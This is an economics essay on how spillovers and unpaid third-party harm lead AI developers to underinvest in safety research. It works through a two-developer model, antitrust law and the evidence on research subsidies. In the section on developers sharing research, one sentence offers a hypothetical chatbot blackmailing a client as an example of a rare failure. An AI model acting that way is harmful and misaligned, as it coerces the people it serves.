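# Research Subsidies and Output Limits as Policies for AI Safety Research with Spillovers

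## What are safety research spillovers, and why does policy come into it?

Safety research is work that lowers the expected harm from each unit of AI that a company deploys. Much of it is done by developers, the firms that build AI systems and decide how widely to deploy them, and part of what they learn ends up in their competitors' products. Economists call this a spillover, meaning a benefit that one developer's research gives to others who did not pay for it. A government that wants safer AI can pay for more safety research or limit how much AI these firms deploy, and spillovers affect the choice between these policies.

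Constitutional AI, a training method from the American developer Anthropic, is a well-documented case. When Anthropic published it in December 2022, a common way to make a chatbot behave was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well with that second model. This typically takes tens of thousands of human judgements. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human judgements about harm with about ten written principles, which they called a constitution. They gave a model prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, instructed it to criticise each answer in the light of a principle and rewrite it, and trained a model on the rewritten answers. That model then produced pairs of answers to further harmful prompts,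 an AI system picked the answer that fitted a principle better, and those picks took the place of the human comparisons in the reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than RLHF models that were equally helpful. (The instructions told them to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so some of the lead may reflect manner.)

Anthropic put the prompts and principles in a public code repository, so rivals could use the method without paying for the experiments behind it. A year later, *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on its Gemini models, described a recipe for safety training data "loosely inspired from Constitutional AI", with variants of Google's content policy as the constitution. The Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it had used "the constitutional AI approach" for tasks where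 no program can check the answer. The Swiss AI Initiative aligned its model Apertus in a similar way, with principles drawn from Swiss constitutional values, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). Anthropic has since released *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) under a licence that lets anyone use the text for any purpose without asking.

The record shows that rivals adopted the method, but not how much safer it made their systems. DeepSeek reported better results in "subjective evaluations" and did not report a fall in harm. Google used RLHF on harmful queries alongside its borrowed recipe, so its published results don't isolate the recipe's effect. Later literature is mostly favourable. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) summarises results in which models trained with Constitutional AI and similar methods are more harmless than models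 trained with RLHF alone. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* notes a loss of helpfulness, and cites a case in which the extra machine-written training data degraded a small model. A rival therefore gets some fraction of the benefit, which varies by rival. This fraction is called the spillover rate, written β. It is 0 if a rival's systems gain nothing from the research and 1 if they gain as much as the developer's own.

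### Research that leaks and harm that lands elsewhere

An externality is an effect of an activity that falls at least partly on someone other than the party controlling the activity. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004), in *A Tale of Two Market Failures*, explain the idea with a factory. The owner pays for labour and steel, and so tries not to waste them, but has no such reason to limit the smoke, which harms the neighbours and costs the owner nothing. New technology has the opposite problem, because the firm that develops it pays the whole cost while others get part of the benefit. Left alone, a market produces too much smoke and too little new technology. Economists call both results market failures, meaning that each party does what is sensible for itself and the total comes out worse than it could be.

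Research benefits people other than those who fund it because knowledge is close to a public good, meaning that many people can use it at once without using it up, and it is hard to exclude those who have not paid. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for everyone who walks past, so a single household has little reason to buy one. Kenneth Arrow applied this reasoning to invention in 1962, and *Position* (2025), a proposal to make AI companies release small open versions of their models, restates his conclusion that private actors invest less in ideas than society would prefer because others can copy them.

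A developer could keep its safety methods secret to protect its lead, but that would leave other developers' systems less safe. The public benefits most when every developer uses a safety method, so it is good for these methods to spread. However, the developer that paid for the research gets no reward for the benefits that spill over to others, so it has too little reason to do more safety research.

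However, firms could in theory do more research than is best for society, because a firm that innovates also takes profits from its competitors. Jaffe and colleagues report that knowledge spillovers outweigh this effect in the evidence on research and development in general. That evidence predates the AI industry, and it is an open question whether the same is true of safety research.

The shortfall probably differs from one kind of safety research to another. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal and economic analysis of insurance for AI developers, separates steady improvement of established techniques from exploratory work that might need scientific breakthroughs. Firms have refined RLHF and its descendants extensively without anyone paying them to, and the analysis counts Constitutional AI among those descendants. It suggests that the shortfall is in exploratory research,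 which has large upfront costs and results that spread easily, and it calls public grants essential there. This is an inference from the features of the research, and nobody has measured the gap. The theory predicts too little safety research, but there can still be a fair amount of it, as in the opening example, where Anthropic did the work and then gave it away. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a related shortfall in a model where one company supplies AI to several others, because the supplier does not collect the full value of its safety work.

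AI can also harm third parties, as the smoke does. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endanger both the people who bought the car or chose to ride in it and pedestrians, who had no part in the sale. The manufacturer has some reason to care about its customers, because they may go elsewhere, but it has less reason to care about pedestrians unless it is legally required to.

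Lawsuits, lost customers and damaged reputation all make a developer bear part of the harm its systems cause. That part is the borne share of harm, written λ. If λ is 1, the developer bears all the expected harm and no externality remains. If λ is 0.25, others bear three quarters of it. Damage to reputation can also fall on companies that weren't at fault, because the public may judge an industry as a whole. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recounts how the backlash to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant hit every American operator. A careless AI developer could likewise leave its competitors to bear much of the damage from a backlash. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, caution that the people in these companies care about more than profit, so an analysis that assumes profit is their only motive describes something like the worst case.

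The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review drawing on more than 100 experts, lists market failures among the obstacles to managing AI risk. According to the report, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms fall on third parties, such as the victims of AI-generated intimate imagery. The report adds that firms that spend heavily on reducing risk may fall behind faster competitors, and that it is unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI.

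### How much to research, how much to deploy

A developer makes two choices here. It decides how much safety research to do, and it decides its output, the amount of AI it deploys. Expected harm is the product of the two things these choices control:

expected harm = units deployed × expected harm per unit

Research lowers the harm per unit, while deployment sets the number of units. A company can get one of these right and the other badly wrong, just as a carmaker can fit excellent brakes but sell so many cars that the streets become dangerous.

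Spillovers distort research directly, because the developer ignores what its rivals gain and does too little. Harm to outsiders distorts both research and deployment. A developer that pays for a quarter of the harm will keep deploying after another unit's full cost to society exceeds its value. It will also undervalue research, because it saves only 25 cents for each dollar of harm that research prevents. Jaffe and colleagues describe clean technology as "doubly underprovided" for the same two reasons. The size of the research shortfall depends on β and λ together, and calculating it requires a numerical example.

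So a policy that corrects one choice can leave the other unchanged, or nearly so. If a government pays for safety research until developers do exactly the right amount, each unit of AI is safer, but some harm remains. Outsiders still suffer most of it, so developers still have reason to deploy too much. If a regulator instead holds deployment to exactly the right amount, a developer still earns nothing by improving a rival's systems. Even a perfect liability law, which made developers pay for all the harm their own systems cause, would not reward them for preventing harm from other developers' systems.

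A developer that ignores harm to outsiders tends to deploy too much, but a developer with few competitors also tends to limit output to keep its price up. If the second effect is larger, the developer might deploy too little.

### Subsidies, limits and what counts as success

A research subsidy is public money that lowers a developer's cost of doing safety research. If the state pays 30 of every 100 dollars, the developer pays 70, so it may take on projects that were not worth 100 dollars to it but are worth 70. The state can pay through a grant or a tax credit, and either way the developer still decides whether to do the research.

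Governments can limit output with a cap or a tax. A cap sets a legal maximum, while a tax charges the developer for each unit it deploys and lets it decide how many are worth deploying. Jaffe and colleagues describe the same two options for pollution, charging the polluter or restricting the quantity. A regulator who knows every firm's costs and benefits can reach the same output with either. Both require a measure of output, and it is far from clear what that measure should be for AI.

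Economists compare such policies by their effect on welfare, which here means the benefits of AI to everyone, minus the costs of production and research, minus all harm, whoever suffers it. Taxes and subsidies cancel out of this sum. When the state pays a developer 30 dollars toward a 100-dollar research project, taxpayers are 30 dollars poorer and the developer is 30 dollars richer. The cost to society is the 100 dollars' worth of researchers' time and computing power that the project uses. This ignores the cost of raising the money, which in practice is not zero. A subsidy therefore raises welfare only through research that the developer would not have done without it.

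The first-best is the combination of research and deployment levels that a planner with complete information and control would choose to maximize welfare. No government is in that position. The second-best is the best result attainable when some information or some policy is missing. It can require different levels of research and deployment, because missing information or a missing policy changes how the remaining policies should be set. For example, a regulator may be able to cap output but have no money for research. Developers then do too little research, which makes each unit of AI more dangerous than it would be in the first-best, so the cap should be lower than the first-best level of deployment.

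Climate policy has a similar structure, with emissions in place of harm and clean technology in place of safety research. An article in Grist, an environmental magazine, states the standard lesson: "Two market failures require the use of two policy instruments." It cites studies in which combining a carbon price with research support cost less than using either alone. For AI, the rule is a reasonable starting guess, but it needs checking because a policy aimed at one choice can also affect the other. Safer systems are more attractive to deploy, and a developer allowed to deploy fewer units gains less from safety research. We therefore need to ask which instrument corrects which decision, and whether a single instrument can correct both.

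## Why do developers do less safety research than society would want?

Spillovers and harm to outsiders that the developer doesn't pay for both weaken its reason to do safety research. A simple two-developer model can show how much each matters. The model is an illustration and does not come from the literature. Its figures are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates of anything in the AI industry.

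### A model with two developers

The two developers are identical. Each chooses q, the number of units of AI it deploys, and x, the amount of safety research it does. If nobody does any research, each unit causes 40 dollars of expected harm. One point of research takes a dollar off the harm per unit in the developer's own systems and β dollars off in its rival's. Writing S for the total reduction that a developer enjoys:

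S = own research + β × rival's research

harm per unit = 40 − S

The spillover rate β is 0.5 here. If one developer does 10 points of research and the other does none, harm per unit falls from 40 to 30 dollars in the first developer's systems and from 40 to 35 in the second's. Each developer's profit is:

profit = 100q − q²/2 − λq(40 − S) − γx²/2

The first two terms are the value of the AI to its users minus the cost of producing it. The first unit is worth about 100 dollars, and each further unit is worth a dollar less because the most valuable uses come first. The third term is the part of the harm that the developer pays for, which is a share λ of 0.25. The last term is the cost of research, and γ, which is 9, sets how steeply it rises. The first point of research costs 4.50 dollars, and the tenth costs 85.50.

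Welfare is the sum of the two profits with all the harm counted, which means setting λ to 1.

The model is much simpler than reality. In it, each of the two developers collects the full value of its AI from its users, so neither has a reason to limit output to keep the price up. The model also has no competition for customers between the developers, and research always succeeds.

Suppose a developer is considering one more point of research. Harm falls by a dollar on each of its q units, so by q dollars in all, and the developer saves its share of that, λq. The extra point costs γx, which is the slope of the research bill. The developer keeps going while the saving is larger than the cost, and stops where:

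γx = λq

A planner counts all q dollars. The planner also counts the saving in the rival's systems, which is another βq dollars because the rival deploys the same number of units. So the planner stops where:

γx = (1 + β)q

The spillover rate does not appear in the developer's rule for research. The rules for deployment follow in the same way. The developer deploys until the value of the next unit, 100 − q dollars, equals the part of the harm it pays for, λ(40 − S), while the planner deploys until that value equals the whole harm, 40 − S.

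The developer's research rule gives x = 0.25q/9, or q/36. Both developers do the same amount of research, so S = 1.5x, and the deployment rule becomes q = 100 − 0.25(40 − 1.5x), or 90 + 0.375x. Substituting q/36 for x gives q = 90 + q/96, so q ≈ 90.9 and x ≈ 2.5. Welfare is about 1,637 dollars per developer.

The planner's research rule is x = 1.5q/9, or q/6. Substituting this into the planner's deployment rule, q = 60 + 1.5x, gives q = 60 + q/4. The first-best is therefore deployment of q = 80 and research of x ≈ 13.3, with welfare of $2,400 per developer.

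The planner deploys 12% fewer units than the unregulated developers and does more than five times as much research. Total harm per developer falls by about half, from $3,293 to $1,600, mostly because each unit is safer.

### How much of the gap comes from spillovers?

The research gap is 10.8 points. We can trace its sources by removing one cause at a time and solving the model again. Setting λ to 1 makes developers pay for all the harm their own systems cause, but they still ignore what their rival gains. If the two developers instead choose research together to maximise their joint profit, they count each other's savings but still ignore outsiders.

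| Case | Deployment (q) | Research (x) | Harm per unit | Welfare per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated | 90.9 | 2.5 | 36.2 | 1,637 |
| Research chosen jointly | 91.4 | 3.8 | 34.3 | 1,763 |
| Developers pay for all harm (λ = 1) | 72.0 | 8.0 | 28.0 | 2,304 |
| First-best | 80.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 2,400 |

If developers pay for all the harm, research rises from 2.5 to 8 points, which closes about half of the gap. Spillovers explain the other half. But if we correct for spillovers first, they explain only 1.3 points, or 12% of the gap, and unpaid harm explains 88%. The split depends on the order because the two causes multiply. At any given level of deployment, unpaid harm makes a developer undervalue research by a factor of 4 and spillovers by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 6. A developer that pays for only a quarter of the harm from its own systems will also value only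 a quarter of what outsiders gain when its research makes a rival's systems safer, even if the two developers act as one.

Unpaid harm lowers welfare more than spillovers do, whichever is corrected first. Each unregulated developer's choices cost society 763 dollars. Correcting unpaid harm alone recovers 667 dollars of that, while correcting spillovers alone recovers 126. Much of the 667 dollars comes from lower deployment, and joint research does not reduce deployment.

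These proportions depend on the parameter values. With β at 0.5, spillovers would be the larger factor if developers paid for more than two thirds of the harm. Spillovers would also matter more in a larger industry, because each piece of research would help more rivals. With five developers, the planner's rule would be γx = (1 + 4 × 0.5)q = 3q, while the developer's rule would stay the same.

The gap also widens as more research spills over. If β rises from 0.2 to 0.8, first-best research roughly doubles, from 9.5 to 18.8 points, while unregulated research stays at about 2.5. Developers in this model don't cut their research because it spills over, but they don't increase it either, even though it becomes more valuable to everyone.

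Preventing spillovers would be a mistake, though, because they make safety cheaper for the industry as a whole. When β is 0.5, both developers can cut their systems' harm per unit by 20 dollars if each does 13.3 points of research, at a cost of 800 dollars per developer. Without spillovers, each would need 20 points, at a cost of 1,800 dollars.

### When the rival is also a competitor

In the model above, a developer loses nothing when its rival's systems improve. Real developers compete for customers, so a method that helps a rival may reduce their own sales. Economists studied this case for ordinary industrial research in the 1980s. *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance* (Spence, 1984) showed that spillovers tend to weaken a firm's reason to invest. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) presented a simpler model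 that became a standard starting point.

In the model, two firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers production costs rather than harm. Each point of research cuts the firm's own cost per unit by one dollar and its rival's by β dollars. Both firms sell the same product to the same customers, so when one produces more, the price falls for both.

One firm's research therefore affects its rival in two ways. It lowers the rival's costs, but it also makes the firm a tougher competitor. In the equation for the rival's output, the benefit has a weight of 2β and the harm has a weight of 1, so the rival gains overall only if β is above 0.5.

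Each firm does less research as β rises, because more of its work strengthens a competitor. Suppose, for example, that the price buyers will pay starts 100 dollars above the initial cost per unit and falls by a dollar with each unit sold, and that γ is 3. Each firm then does about 16 points of research when β is 0.2, 13 when it is 0.5 and 11 when it is 0.8, while a planner would want about 26, 40 and 65. The gap widens because firms do less research as the planner wants more, whereas in the safety model only the planner's target changes.

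D'Aspremont and Jacquemin then let the firms choose research together while still competing on sales. With the same numbers, joint research comes to about 10, 13 and 18 points. When the spillover β is above 0.5, each firm's research helps the other on balance. Cooperating firms take this benefit into account and do more research, which lowers their costs and raises their output. When β is below 0.5, each firm's research hurts the other, so cooperating firms do less of it.

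The two economists also considered firms that coordinate both research and sales, as a single monopoly would. When spillovers are large, these firms do the most research of any market arrangement, because they keep more of what it earns, but they produce the least. The 1988 article also ranked this arrangement first for research when spillovers are small, because of an error in an inequality. In a correction under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) found that when β is 0.4 or less, firms that don't cooperate at all come closest to the planner's level of research. In every case, the planner wants more research than any market arrangement delivers.

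So it matters how high β is for AI safety. According to the correction, β tends to be higher when research is general and far from a finished product, when firms make similar products, and when firms agree to exchange results. Much safety research meets the first two conditions. Constitutional AI, for example, worked on a type of model that every large developer was building, and others could adapt it from a short description. This suggests that β is fairly high for published methods, though nobody has estimated it.

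The safety model and the 1988 model also differ in whether customers notice the research. If customers can see that one system is safer, safety research wins business from rivals, as lower costs do in the 1988 model, so competition gives developers some reason to do it. But customers can't easily notice research that makes a rare disaster rarer, so the safety model is probably closer to the truth for that kind of research.

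### What is known about the size of research spillovers

A firm's research can leak knowledge to other firms and take business from competitors. These two effects are hard to tell apart in data because firms that can learn from each other often compete too.

*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) uses data on American firms to separate the effect of leaked knowledge from the effect of business lost to rivals. It measures how close two firms are in technology by comparing the fields in which they hold patents, and how close they are in the market by comparing the industries in which they sell. A maker of jet engines and a maker of power station turbines, for example, might hold similar patents but have no customers in common. If research at one raises the value of the other, this is probably because knowledge has leaked. The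 study concludes that leaks far outweigh lost business, and that the return on research to society is at least twice the return to the firm that pays for it.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in the working paper *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the earlier analysis with 15 more years of data, up to 2015, and 1,985 firms. A firm's market value rose when firms with similar technology did more research, and fell when its competitors did. They estimated that the return on an extra dollar of research was 57.7% for society and 13.6% for the firm, so society's return was about four times the firm's. Firms also did more research when others with similar technology did more, so these data show no sign that firms wait for others' results instead of doing their own research.

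The estimates may partly reflect booms rather than spillovers, because firms in a booming field tend to spend more on research and gain value at the same time, even if they learn nothing from each other. To address this, Lucking and colleagues used changes in research tax credits, which alter research spending for reasons unrelated to a boom. The link between neighbours' research and a firm's market value then shrank by two thirds, though the effect on productivity stayed about the same. The direction of the result looks solid, but the exact ratio is less certain.

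None of these studies measures safety research specifically. They track market value, sales, patents and research spending, and they cover research of every kind across the economy. If a safety method stops a rival's model from helping someone build a weapon, the people who would have died benefit, but the rival's sales may not rise. Developers also spread many safety methods through papers and public code, which a comparison of patents would miss. The ratio of four might therefore be too low for safety research, or too high if rivals read the published work but don't apply it.

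Some evidence points to a shortfall in safety research specifically, but it is only opinion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for a company that insures AI, cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to get more or much more priority. A smaller share answered "much more" when the question listed biased AI among its examples, which the article takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected part of safety research. The experts did not have to say who should pay or what other work should be reduced.

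### Developers have a reason to share

There is an argument that developers gain from giving safety research away. If a chatbot cannot do what a client needs, the client switches to a competitor, which can easily show that its own chatbot can. A client blackmailed by a chatbot may instead give up on AI altogether, because such failures are rare and a competitor cannot easily show that its chatbot is safer. On this view, a developer loses customers when its rivals have accidents, so it should publish its safety methods and keep its capability research secret. The publication of Constitutional AI fits this argument well.

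American nuclear operators behaved in much the same way after the backlash to the Three Mile Island accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recounts that they concluded they were "hostages of each other" and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, does research and collects its members' best practices. The industry's mutual insurer later required operators to be members in order to get cover. The article calls this an unusually effective case of self-regulation. However, the operators acted only after a disaster, and government regulators who could revoke their licences backed the arrangement.

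Part of the argument is open to question, because customers can easily notice some safety work, such as getting a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. A developer that shares such work gives away a selling point.

But suppose the argument is right. We can add it to the model by having each developer bear 10% of the harm its rival's systems cause, in addition to the 25% it already bears of the harm from its own systems. Each developer now gains when its research makes its rival safer, so it wants its results to spread. Its research rule becomes γx = (0.25 + 0.5 × 0.10)q, and research rises from 2.5 to 3.0 points. If both developers then share more of their results, raising β to 0.8, research rises to 3.4 points.

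The sharing makes both developers' systems safer and is clearly worth having, but it also widens the gap between the research developers do and what a planner would want. When β rises to 0.8, first-best research goes from 13.3 to 18.8 points because each result protects more people, and the gap grows from about 10 points to about 15. A developer can be entirely willing to share its research and still do far too little of it, because results are expensive to produce even though sharing them costs almost nothing.

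A shared reputation can even reduce research. The 10% in the last example was an extra loss, but it may instead shift from the careless developer to its rival. Each developer then bears 15% of its own harm and 10% of its rival's, and research falls from 2.5 to 2.1 points. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls this free-riding.

### Joint research and antitrust law

Since sharing results is not enough, developers could also decide together how much research to do (second row of the table). Research then rises by half, from 2.5 to 3.8 points, and society gains 126 dollars per developer. Each developer's own profit rises by only about 7 dollars, from 4,107 to 4,114, because outsiders get most of the benefit. When the private gain is this small, even a modest legal risk can deter developers.

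Antitrust law makes it legally risky for developers in the United States to work together on safety. The Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, including agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output. They judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the damage. In a legal analysis, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) considers several kinds of joint safety work: testing each other's models, reporting incidents, exchanging methods, pooling computing power and building models for safety testing. He thinks most of this would perhaps survive a court challenge. But a developer also has to consider the cost of an investigation, and private parties can sue as well as the government.

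Developers still cooperate on some safety work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. They tested only models that were already public, and *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason. Testing unreleased models could catch problems before release, but it could also give a competitor information about future products.

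American law already reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the authorities can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. Felstead believes that joint work on testing methods and technical benchmarks would probably qualify. Developers can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Guidelines on cooperation between competitors would have given them further reassurance, but the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew these in December 2024. Felstead proposes new guidelines that cover AI safety, or an exemption like the one Congress gave companies in 2015 for exchanging information about cyberattacks.

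An agreement to deploy less is much harder to defend than an agreement to do joint research. Felstead examines a proposal under which developers would all pause work on similar models whenever one model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. A contract to do this could count as an agreement to restrict output. Courts ordinarily condemn such agreements automatically, and the 1993 act excludes them from its protection. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that respond to specific dangers.

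The legal distinction between research and output agreements makes sense in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, where joint research can raise output and lower prices, while joint control of sales reduces output and raises prices. It fits AI less well if much of the harm falls on outsiders. In the safety model, unregulated developers deploy about 91 units each when 80 would be best, so an agreement to deploy less could raise welfare. However, competitors could use the same kind of agreement to raise prices, and a court would have trouble telling the two motives apart. Felstead notes that developers do not violate antitrust law by complying with a law or regulation that requires a pause.

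## What does a public subsidy for safety research achieve on its own?

In the two-developer model, suppose the state pays σ dollars for each point of safety research. An extra point now earns the developer σ dollars as well as its share of the harm prevented, so it stops where:

γx = λq + σ

The deployment rule stays the same, and developers still pay for a quarter of the harm.

### The best subsidy in the model

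The subsidy that raises welfare most is 115 dollars per point of research. It increases research to 15.4 points and welfare from 1,637 to 2,305 dollars per developer, which recovers 668 of the 763 dollars that unregulated choices cost society. A subsidy of about 96 dollars per point would bring research to its first-best level of 13.3 points, but welfare would be slightly lower, at about 2,288 dollars.

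The subsidy also raises deployment from 90.9 to 95.8 units, although the planner wants 80. The subsidized research cuts harm per unit from 36.2 to 16.8 dollars. The developer bears a quarter of that harm, so its share falls from about 9 dollars per unit to about 4, and it deploys units that were not worth deploying before. The last unit is worth 4.21 dollars to its user and causes 16.84 dollars of harm.

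This extra deployment is why the best subsidy buys more research than the first-best. A point of research protects nearly 96 units instead of 80, so it prevents more harm. (Each point also leads developers to deploy slightly more, which costs society about 5 dollars and holds the best subsidy down a little.)

With the subsidy alone, total harm is 1,613 dollars per developer, almost the same as the first-best figure of 1,600. But society spends 1,073 dollars per developer on research, compared with 800 in the first-best outcome, partly to protect users of AI that should not have been deployed.

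The subsidy is also very large. At 115 dollars per point, it covers 83% of the cost of the last point of research. Because the early points are cheaper, this flat payment gives each developer 1,775 dollars for research that cost 1,073. If the state instead refunded 83% of the research bill, the developer would make the same choices and the state would pay 888 dollars per developer. The difference does not affect welfare in the model, although raising public money has a cost in practice.

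These results assume that spending on research makes AI much safer. If research cost ten times as much (a γ of 90), the best subsidy would recover only 12% of the welfare lost through unregulated choices. Developers would still deploy about 90 units each, and each unit would be nearly as dangerous as it would be without the subsidy.

### When a subsidy is enough

Suppose developers pay for all the harm their own systems cause, so λ is 1. They then follow the same deployment rule as the planner, and their only remaining mistake is to ignore the rival's gain from their research, which is βq dollars per point. At the first-best deployment of 80 units, this gain is 0.5 × 80 = 40 dollars per point.

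A subsidy of 40 dollars therefore gives 9x = 80 + 40, or about 13.3 points of research. Deployment rises here as well, from 72 to 80 units, but this time the increase is good for society because each added unit is worth more than the harm it causes.

The result also requires that developers have no market power, because a subsidy for the spillover would not stop them from holding back output to keep prices up.

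The table compares these cases with a 25% tax credit, the rate in an American proposal discussed below.

| Share of harm developers pay for | Subsidy | Research (x) | Deployment (q) | Harm per unit | Welfare per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | None | 2.5 | 90.9 | 36.2 | 1,637 |
| A quarter | 25% credit | 3.4 | 91.3 | 34.9 | 1,722 |
| A quarter | 115 dollars per point | 15.4 | 95.8 | 16.8 | 2,305 |
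| All | None | 8.0 | 72.0 | 28.0 | 2,304 |
| All | 25% credit | 11.4 | 77.1 | 22.9 | 2,388 |
| All | 40 dollars per point | 13.3 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 2,400 |

The credit adds about 85 dollars of welfare whether developers pay for a quarter of the harm or all of it. This closes 87% of the gap to the first-best when developers pay for all of the harm, but only 11% when they pay for a quarter, because the credit then also has to make up for the harm they ignore.

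Full liability is hard to achieve, though, because courts would have to trace each harm to the system that caused it, and the developer would need enough money to pay. A large enough catastrophe would bankrupt any company, so the developer would never bear all of the expected harm.

### Credits, grants, public laboratories, prizes and compute

In the model, a subsidy is a payment per point of research. Real subsidies vary in which decision they change and who owns the result.

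A tax credit refunds part of each dollar that a company spends on qualifying research. The company chooses the projects and normally owns the results, so it can keep them secret unless the law requires disclosure. *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2020) notes that credits require less administration than grants and reduce the risk that officials pick bad projects for political reasons. But a company will choose the projects worth most to itself, and a credit gives it no reason to prefer those that help its rivals.

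A grant pays for a particular project. It can be the reason the project gets done, but it changes nothing if the recipient would have done the project anyway. The funder can choose research that many developers could use, and can make publication a condition of the contract.

A government can also employ the researchers itself. This does not change the developer's costs, it adds to the knowledge everyone can use, and the government can publish the research it owns. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has recruited more than 100 technical staff. Access is a difficulty, because developers have the most advanced models and the large amounts of computing power that some safety research needs.

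A prize pays only for success, so researchers must fund their own attempts. It therefore suits wealthy companies better than small teams. The sponsor can require winners to publish their work. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, which would have to publish certain safety practices or tools. He thinks the medal's prestige would matter to researchers who already compete over citations and benchmark rankings.

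Free computing power reduces one cost of research. It favours large experiments over theory, and does little for a team that cannot pay its staff. In a private example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits of up to $50,000 on the company's own platform for safety research on models that anyone can download. Such credits need not affect who owns the findings, but a public funder could ask for publication in return.

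Arbel also suggests a way to reward spillovers without a subsidy. The inventor of a safety method could patent it but would have to license it to everyone on fair terms for a modest royalty. Rivals would then pay for some of the benefit they receive. But the royalty would make the method slightly more expensive to adopt, which is a drawback if the aim is for every developer to use it.

### Crowding out

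Crowding out happens when public spending replaces private spending instead of adding to it. It cannot happen in the model so far, because each point of research reduces the harm per unit by one dollar, however much research came before. Public research therefore doesn't make further private research less valuable.

Real research probably has diminishing returns. Suppose the next point of research takes a dollar off when a developer has no earlier results to draw on, 75 cents when it has 10 points and 50 cents when it has 20. Suppose also that a public laboratory does 10 points of research that both developers can use in full. If deployment stays at 90 units, each developer cuts its own research by a quarter, from 2.3 to 1.7 points. Together they cut about 1.1 points while the laboratory adds 10, so the public still gains a great deal.

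The loss is much larger if the laboratory does a project that a developer was about to start. The public funding then saves the developer some money without making anything safer. This is another reason for public funders to favour exploratory research, which developers are less likely to do themselves.

Public and private laboratories hire from the same pool of safety researchers. Training a new one takes years, so a sudden increase in funding may mostly raise salaries and move researchers from one employer to another.

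### How much extra research do subsidies buy?

Additionality is the research that happens only because of a subsidy. It is hard to measure because companies that claim subsidies tend to be those already planning research.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues used a change in British tax law to get around this. Britain lets companies deduct more from their taxable profits than they spend on research, and small and medium-sized companies get a larger deduction. In 2008, the government doubled the asset limit for the larger deduction from €43 million to €86 million. It also raised the rates. A qualifying company could then deduct £175 for every £100 of research, while a larger one could deduct £130. A smaller company with no profits could take a cash payment instead.

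A company with €85 million of assets is much like one with €87 million, but only the first was under the new limit. The economists therefore compared companies just below and just above the limit, an approach called a regression discontinuity design. They sorted companies by their 2007 assets, from before the new limit took effect, and found no sign that companies had bunched below it.

Research spending more than doubled among companies below the cutoff, and their patents rose by about 60%, which suggests that they did real research rather than just relabelling other spending. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimate that the whole scheme generated about $2 of private research for every $1 of public money between 2006 and 2011. Companies working on similar technology also became more innovative, which is direct evidence of spillovers.

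The largest AI developers would probably respond less to a subsidy. The journal version of the study, *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023), attributes the large effects to companies that were short of money. Leading AI developers can raise billions, so a lack of cash is unlikely to limit their safety research.

Arbel replies that money was not the obstacle for drug companies either. The American Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave them a tax credit for research on rare diseases, and hundreds of such drugs won approval in the following decades. Arbel argues that the credit changed which projects rich companies chose. He thinks a subsidy could do the same in AI, because OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but, he writes, gave it 1% to 2%. The precedent is encouraging, but the act also gave these drugs seven years of market exclusivity, which may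 have mattered more than the credit.

Other studies of research tax credits usually find that a 1% fall in the cost of research raises spending by 1% to 2%, according to surveys cited by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues. At those rates, a 25% credit would raise spending by roughly a third to three quarters. In the model it raises spending by 79%, which is on the optimistic side. The best subsidy in the model multiplies research spending by 37, which is even further from anything in this evidence.

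Subsidies can also fail because companies misuse them. Boeing and Peters (2024) studied Chinese companies that received research subsidies between 2001 and 2011 and found that 42% used the money for something other than research, with misused grants making up 53% of the total. Had companies spent the money as intended, the subsidies would have raised research spending by more than the amount of the subsidies. Instead, they partly crowded out private spending, and misuse cut the policy's effectiveness by more than half.

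China has since invested public money in AI companies. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* summarises a study which found that, of the AI companies with both public and private venture capital, 71% got the public money first. This suggests that private investors took it as a signal. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, which covers more than AI, also finds that a shift from subsidies to public venture capital drew in private investment rather than crowding it out. But private investors want products that sell, so this effect may not carry over to research that prevents harm to third parties. The Stanford summary also says it is unclear whether the innovation justifies the cost.

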